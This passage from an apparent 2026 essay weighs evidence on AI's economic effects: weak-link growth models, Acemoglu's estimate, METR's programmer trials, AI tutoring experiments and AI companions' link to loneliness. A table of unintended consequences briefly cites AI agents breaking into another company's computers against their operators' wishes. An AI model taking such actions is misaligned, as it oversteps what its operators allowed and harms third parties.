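Even if cheap, capable AI overcame all of those obstacles, it might not change the economy much. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that rate did not rise when electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Desktop computers now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has not risen nearly as much. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones, suggests that all of those inventions may have been needed to keep growth at 2%.

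In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones (not the Ben Jones who writes about bottlenecks in innovation) calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it may well speed up growth eventually. But he expects a long delay, because people still have to do the tasks that machines cannot. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, though someone has to decide which matrix to invert.

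### Why free software would add so little

Suppose AI made all software free and unlimited. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones estimates that the country would be only about 2% richer. The result comes from a standard production function, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply to automation. It is easiest to follow with just two groups of tasks. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, B the output of all other tasks, and Y the output of the whole economy:

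Y^(−ρ) = a·A^(−ρ) + b·B^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 3% more of it relative to the others, so they end up spending a smaller share of their money on it. The argument depends on σ being less than 1, which makes ρ positive. The derivation then takes four steps:

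1. In a competitive economy, the first group earns a share of income s = a·A^(−ρ) / Y^(−ρ).
2. The second group earns the rest, so b·B^(−ρ) = (1 − s)·Y^(−ρ).
3. Now let AI do unlimited amounts of the first group's tasks. As A grows without limit, A^(−ρ) shrinks to zero, and only the second group's term remains.
4. The new output Y′ therefore satisfies Y′^(−ρ) = (1 − s)·Y^(−ρ), which gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

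With s = 2% and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The table shows the gain for other values of σ and for larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour earns one third of GDP.

| σ | Software free (2% of GDP) | All cognitive labour free (one third) | Half of all inputs free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
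| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The familiar 2% figure assumes σ = 0.5. With the lower values that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. The choice of σ matters much more for larger parts of the economy. Depending on σ, free cognitive labour could raise the country's income by 11% or more than triple it.

These figures also assume that the supply of everything else stays the same. This assumption matters little for software, but if AI did all cognitive work, people who now earn half of all wages would lose their current jobs. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which is large by historical standards but far short of 30%.

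### The evidence that tasks substitute poorly

Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have estimated how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole, and they almost always find an elasticity below 1. One review of many studies put it at 0.3, and recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines.

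They also cite spending on computers. The share of US business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

I think this is good evidence about past computers, which mostly needed human operators, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace those operators.

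### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti next work out how much machines have contributed to growth so far. They divide the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and other sources of growth, such as higher quality. The second part is the boost from machines improving faster than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year at most, capital's share at 0.35 and the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement at 3.6 percentage points or more. These give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official figure.

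In this account, automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth, because slow human work on the other tasks would have limited the gains from better machines.

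The count of tasks is the weak point. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the finding disappears.

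### Growth when machines also help with research

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and part of that output pays for research that produces more ideas. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds it up too. This loop is held back because new ideas get harder to find and people improve at their remaining tasks by only 0.5% a year.

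A single number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, roughly the historical values, Φ is just under 1. Lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to about 0.9, but doubling the pace of automation raises it to about 1.8. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to the pace of automation than to a modest change in σ.

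They simulate two main cases. In the baseline, automation continues its historical pattern. In the fastest case, every machine improves as quickly as machines in the computer industry have, which widens the gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people from 3.6 percentage points to 9.5. They warn in the March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and Jones presented new ones in a talk that May.

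| Result | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: growth around 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Fastest: growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Fastest: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fastest: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fastest: income in 2040 compared with the 2% trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The baseline supports the sceptics, at least for this century. In the March version, its growth rate would eventually approach 19% a year, but so slowly that hardly anyone now alive would notice the change. The fastest case supports them much less. Income more than triples relative to trend by 2040, and in the March version it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links therefore imply that AI will change growth little only if automation also continues at roughly its past pace.

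The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If 5% of tasks always needed people, making the other 95% free would multiply output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve. Past data cannot show whether such tasks exist, because in the baseline the paths with and without them look the same for about 75 years.

### Acemoglu's estimate for ten years

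The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a lower number by a simpler route. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of GDP. His estimate multiplies four numbers:

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
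| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | 0.66% |

The result is a rise in TFP of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers this estimate to about 0.55%, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks that depend on context and judgement.

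The first two inputs now look too low. The first input comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts the exposed share of labour income at 40%, which alone would double Acemoglu's result to 1.3%. The second input, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, which is a questionable basis for estimates about agents that write software. The third input also predates those agents, though better models may not save firms more.

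If AI affected 40% of tasks, and firms could profitably automate 60% of those and save 40% of the labour cost, TFP would rise by about 5% over ten years, or half a percentage point a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024, calculated 0.7 points a year. Both figures are several times Acemoglu's, but neither would make AI transformative by any of the growth definitions.

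Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected 0.55% and thought really large gains would need something close to AGI. A month later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said he would revise his estimate upwards "a little bit, but not radically". He said models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed slowly. He acknowledged that AI agents might produce those applications within two or three years, which he called a potential "game-changer".

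A more basic criticism is that the formula counts only savings on existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that it excludes the most important ways AI could affect the economy, yet is presented as covering the whole economy. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter and regards them as the best route to large gains, but because the formula leaves them out, it cannot show that the gains from them will be small.

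### AI as normal technology

Jones and Acemoglu ask what AI would do once firms used it, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how long adoption takes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing an AI method, applying it in a product, and adopting that product. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. A hospital with access to an excellent diagnostic model still has to test it on its own patients, connect it to its records, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

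Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Tawil's *AI Labor Debate* calls people with their view "the patient" because they expect AI to change work over several decades or longer. In a joint article with *AI 2027* authors later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their position therefore depends on both AI's abilities and how slowly institutions change.

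These models have plenty of historical support. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and 0.38% for the next 20. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the historian Paul David, who described the electric factory as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

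Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang brought many of these arguments together in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient in 2023. They argued that the hardest tasks would limit AI's effect on growth, that robotics and unwritten know-how remained serious technical problems, and that regulation and slow-moving organisations would cause further delay. Since no earlier technology had pushed growth above 3% a year, they wanted strong evidence before expecting AI to do so. Their technical argument has since lost some force, at least for work on a computer, but their arguments about the hardest tasks and about regulation and organisations depend less on what AI can do and have held up better.

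### New tasks and new firms

Optimists reply that AI will create work and products that are missing from any list of present tasks. According to AEI's *The End of Work*, about 60% of American workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that people will run out of work, but growth stayed near 2% while those occupations appeared, so it is a poor reason to expect faster growth.

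New firms may matter more than established ones, because they can design everything around AI instead of fitting it into existing departments, contracts and software. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when tasks depend on one another, a firm may have to automate several at once or none, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result, that when AI carries out several steps in a row, small improvements in quality can bring disproportionate gains. Both models suggest that slow early adoption is an unreliable guide to what comes later. But a new firm still needs customers, permits and supplies from the rest of the economy, which may be no faster than before.

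### Robots and automated research

Robots are the most direct answer to the weak-link argument. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the newer version of Jones and Tonetti's model uses a σ of 0.2, but argues that the exact value doesn't matter, because human labour is no longer the weak link once machines can do all the essential human tasks. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think people will probably keep doing jobs such as rewiring renovated buildings and looking after confused patients at night for at least several more decades.

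This is a clear disagreement about a date, and there is little evidence for 2030. The blogger extrapolates from METR's time horizons to physical work, but METR measured those mostly on software tasks. The post also claims that robots now need mainly more data and computing power, plus ordinary hardware engineering. If so, progress could be quick, but land and raw materials would remain scarce, and the blogger expects energy to become a limit.

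Automated research could help remove any remaining weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and allowing AI to make research more productive.

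These are reasonable changes, and some of them would surely speed up growth. But inventors have always had a reason to work on bottlenecks, so the historical data already reflect some of that effort. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest extensions than to build them. Until someone builds them, it is hard to say whether they would bring explosive growth forward by five years or fifty.

### Which growth rates would count against each side

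The growth figures available in 2026 do not settle whether capable AI will change growth much. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that US labour productivity grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and says its growth has been weak since. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, official and private forecasters typically expect GDP to grow 2.0% a year in the medium run. In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks Acemoglu is too pessimistic, suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, about as much as the computer boom did in the late 1990s.

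Growth near 2% fits both Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's baseline. It does not fit Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, which starts at 4.7%, unless that case begins later than they assumed. It is also consistent with the view that growth will break from its trend in the 2030s. People who hold that view can also point to the "productivity J-curve", explained in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), in which firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation that produce no measurable output, so recorded productivity can dip before it rises. This is plausible for a few years, but unless its proponents say when productivity should rise, it could be used to explain away any disappointing figure.

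The thresholds below are rough judgements about what each side would have difficulty explaining.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP about 0.55% higher after ten years | AI raises TFP by 5% or more by 2034 |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | Growth of about 2.6% around 2075 | Income per person grows by more than 4% a year on average from 2030 to 2040 |
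| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | Growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 | Growth is still below 4% in the early 2030s |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Growth is still below 5% in 2035 |

The baseline test covers a decade because an ordinary boom can produce a few good years. The last threshold is generous to the optimists, since growth would still have to rise sixfold in five years.

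Slow growth supports the weak-link argument only if AI has become highly capable. If growth stays at 2% because AI stops improving, the sceptics about feasibility were right, and the economists' models remain untested. Growth figures could also leave out much of what people care about. *Conversable Economist* raises the possibility that AI-assisted medical research will give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which might barely show up in GDP.

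## Randomised trials of what AI users gain and lose

National growth figures mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, oil prices and other factors. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead. During the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, which is about the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles. Perhaps Goblins taught them more maths, or perhaps students who like maths practise more and would have done better anyway.

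A randomised trial removes this doubt by choosing at random who uses AI, or for which tasks. Any other differences between the groups, such as in motivation or ability, are then due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. They usually report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

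Trials can test two sceptical claims about present AI. One is that the promised benefits fail to appear. The other is that AI harms users without their noticing, so they could not report the harm in a survey.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known evidence for both claims comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent,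 running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded most of their work on video.

Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both counts by making code wordier or splitting one job into several. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin toss and measuring the time each one took. Its estimate comes from an equation of this form:

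log T = a + b·log F + c·A

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The constant a sets the general level, b adjusts for the difficulty of the task, and e^c − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. Over 246 tasks, AI increased the time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives an increase of 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the equation corrects for that.

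| Source of estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when it had actually raised it to 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks were fairly well correlated with the actual times, so their mistake was about the effect of AI and not about how long tasks take in general.

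The recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that comes from years on a project with more than a million lines of code. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster.

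Both sceptical claims held in this setting, but the sample was small and the lower end of the interval was a slowdown of only 2%. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### The follow-up that people did not want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the trial's results were unreliable.

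| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The main problem was that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

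Leaving such tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

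TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. Assuming that half the relevant data were missing and resembled the most favourable cases, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which it says deliberately errs on the high side. The missing tasks could still be unlike any in the data, as the developer's comparison of two hours with 20 suggests.

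So the original finding described current tools for less than a year. The two trials do not prove that the effect reversed, since a slowdown of 2 to 9% is within the intervals for both the original and the returning developers, and those who returned were the ones still willing to work without AI. But a sceptic who in late 2026 cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is relying on long-superseded models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about the time it can take to recruit participants, run a trial and publish it.

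The gap between what developers believed and what was measured has held up better as a finding, because it concerns people's judgement more than any particular model. METR still distrusts the very large speed-ups that some developers now report, and this gap is a reason to do so.

METR has since tried a design that does not ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot measures progress between models, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

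### Three tutoring trials with different results

Education is a good place to look for AI's promised benefits because the promise is specific. Good one-to-one tutoring by people raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, while an AI conversation costs almost nothing. Three trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI can deliver similar gains. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI) covers schools in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers the University of Maryland.

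| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 12 schools | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit of random assignment | 48 classrooms | 53 grade-level groups | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One term |
| Group with AI | Teacher-led maths lessons using Gemini | Khan Academy maths practice with the AI tutor Khanmigo | Optional chatbot on the course website |
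| Group without it | Standard lessons | Other remedial teaching and software | The same or similar courses without the chatbot |
| Use | About 15 hours per class | Messages on a third of practice days for the median student | About 15% of students tried it |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | The district's maths test | Final course grades |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

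In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each lesson's aims, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, although the interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Stronger students gained more. From these figures, a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06 standard deviations, and one who started one above would gain about 0.45.

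Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance, gave both groups of teachers the same training, and had the outside firm score the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. A bigger limitation is that the classes with AI also worked in pairs, on shared devices and in a new lesson format, while the other classes had standard lessons. The trial therefore shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the gain came from Gemini. Google and Fab AI describe the combination as an integrated approach in which the teachers were essential.

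Students in Tennessee used the tutor Khanmigo, which was set up to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers, during daily remedial sessions. Almost all (96%) tried it at least once, but in the second year the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

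Khan reads the trial more favourably in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasising a gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part actively for a full year. That is a respectable gain for about $15 per student. But Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy practice without AI. This suggests that the AI tutor added little, though the trial doesn't prove it, because no group was randomly assigned to Khan Academy without the tutor.

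### Whether the Maryland chatbot lowered grades

The Maryland result looks like strong evidence of harm. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

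Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that few students used the chatbot. If only 15% of students tried it and the whole effect came through them, their grades must have fallen by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15). That would put a typical student in the bottom 1% of the class, yet about 40% of the users had only one session.

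The chatbot could have affected other students if instructors taught differently because it was available. Liu and colleagues found that users were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions, but that hardly explains a large fall in the whole class's grades. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Each group had only 15 instructors, so a few strict markers, or a few who set fewer online activities, could make a big difference. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

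Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, said the study had no clear findings (Palmer 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). That seems right. The trial gives good evidence that students ignore a chatbot that isn't built into their course, but weak evidence that having one lowers their grades.

### What explains the different signs

How much people use AI, and in what way, probably matters most. In Sierra Leone, teachers built AI into lessons that everyone attended, and students asked for direct answers in only 5% of conversations. In Maryland, students had to seek out the chatbot themselves, and 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. At the end of the term, only two of the instructors had the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it.

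The trials also differed in what participants could use instead of the AI being tested. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an extra source of explanations may be worth more there. The control group in Tennessee often had other practice software, and Maryland students in both groups could use ChatGPT on their own. The Maryland trial therefore measured the effect of adding one more chatbot rather than the effect of having any AI at all.

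Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The interval for Sierra Leone reaches down to 0.03, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee.

A fourth trial suggests that university students can benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI. Together, the trials support the sceptics about AI tutors that schools merely make available, but not about those that teachers build into a course.

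### Evidence that AI weakens skills

Students can do better work with AI while learning less. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without it, but did worse on later exams taken without AI. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

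*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* found no such loss. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) divided 334 university students into three groups. One had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor after reading alone for a while, and the third could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first.

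The tasks may explain the difference. A student who gets the answer to a practice problem from AI skips the practice, but a student who asks AI about a textbook still has to remember the material. Fischer and colleagues' students also earned money for doing well on the test, so they had a reason to learn. The experiment covered only their preparation for one exam, so it provides little evidence about what students remember months later or how they behave once the novelty wears off.

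AI use can also harm people other than the user. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports a trial in which teachers received an AI assistant for their work. Their students found lessons less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. According to FutureEd, students of teachers who had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on standardised final exams. The trial's lead author, Alp Sungu, suggests that teachers may be using AI as a "crutch". A survey asking those teachers whether AI helped them would probably have missed the harm to their students.

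All three experiments measured how much students learned, so they do not show whether AI makes people lose skills they already have. To test that, researchers would need to have some competent workers use AI for months or years while others do not, and then compare how well both groups work without it.

### Questions that trials cannot answer

A trial compares people who use AI with people who don't, within a society that is otherwise the same for both. It cannot show what happens when everyone uses AI. If one programmer becomes 20% faster, that programmer can finish more work or go home earlier. If all programmers become 20% faster, the price of software may fall, companies may commission more of it, and the number of programming jobs may rise or fall. Researchers have no second economy without AI in which to measure the difference. Estimates such as Acemoglu's have the same problem, because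 they take savings on individual tasks from experiments and have to add assumptions about the rest of the economy.

Trials also provide no direct evidence about systems that nobody has built. METR's first trial could not have shown what Claude Fable 5 would do for programmers, let alone what transformative AI would do, so its result does not support the claim that such AI is infeasible. Trials cannot measure the risk of existential catastrophe either, because such an event could happen only once and would affect everyone, leaving no control group.

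A more practical problem is that studying effects that build up slowly takes long trials, and people may be unwilling to go without AI for that long. The Tennessee trial was unusually long and still lasted only two school years. Surveys find that many young people use AI as a companion, but measuring the effects of ten years of such use would require a comparison group willing to go without it for that long. METR could not persuade enough programmers to go without AI for half their tasks, even at $50 an hour.

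## The record of deployed AI: jobs, prices, companionship and security

Where researchers cannot run a trial, they rely on records of what happened after people started using AI. Critics search these records for unintended consequences, which are outcomes that the people who caused them did not aim for, even if they foresaw them. A company that buys memory chips for a data centre may know that this will raise phone prices, but that is not why it buys the chips. Some unintended consequences are good, and the harmful ones fall into four kinds.

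| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | People who use AI end up worse off | A teenager becomes lonelier after months of talking to a chatbot |
| Harm to third parties | One person's or firm's use of AI costs someone else | A graduate cannot find a first job because employers give the work to AI |
| Market effects | Demand for AI changes prices or supplies for everyone | Phones become dearer because data centres need the same chips |
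| Unwanted actions | An AI system does something its operators did not want | AI agents break into another company's computers |

The kinds overlap, since lost jobs are also a market effect and an unwanted action often harms a third party. An effect can also be partly intended. An employer who installs AI to save on staff intends to hire fewer people, but not to leave beginners across the country unable to find work.

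All these records have gaps, and nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. A company may not notice what its AI did, or may keep quiet about it, and users can misjudge how AI affects them, as the programmers in METR's study did. News coverage skews the record toward harm, because it reports a break-in by AI agents but not the millions of harmless conversations.

### AI companions and loneliness

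In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

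Young people who use AI companions may be lonelier because the companions make them lonely, because lonely people are more likely to look for a companion, or because something else, such as moving to a new town, leads to both. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely and AI has no effect on loneliness. If 150 of the lonely ones and 180 of the others use an AI companion, 33% of the whole group use one, as in the survey. Among users, 45% are lonely (150 of 330), compared with 22% of non-users (150 of 670). If the companions instead helped 30 of the lonely users stop being lonely, users would still be lonelier than non-users, at 36% (120 of 330) against 22%. A survey taken at one moment could therefore find this correlation whether companions harm people, help them or do nothing.

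Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative, because they can show whether AI use rises before or after loneliness does. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked major life events, and that the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely was "a pretty clear no". That counts against Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI companions could relieve American loneliness. The Star's headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots make people lonelier. This is harder to establish with such a study, because something the researchers did not record could still affect both chatbot use and loneliness.

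The best causal evidence comes from an experiment on ordinary AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. The longer break reduced loneliness, with an estimated effect of −0.10 (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). Participants who took the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

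This is fairly good evidence that using AI can make people a little lonelier, even if they never treat it as a friend. But participants knew how long their break was, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made a special effort to see people. Curiously, the estimated effect was larger, at −0.16, two weeks after they had gone back to AI. They may have kept up the habits they formed during the break. If so, the new habits caused the improvement, and people might acquire them without giving up AI.

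Defenders of AI companions can reply that the harm is small and that other people are still central to young people's lives. About 93% of those Gallup surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. That is reassuring about the average user, but less so about the other 7%, who may depend on AI the most. The harm may also be fixable. Guided AI tutors avoided the loss of learning that unrestricted chatbots caused, and companies could similarly design assistants to suggest asking a friend or colleague, though they have less reason to if people would then use the product less.

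### Memory chips and the price of phones

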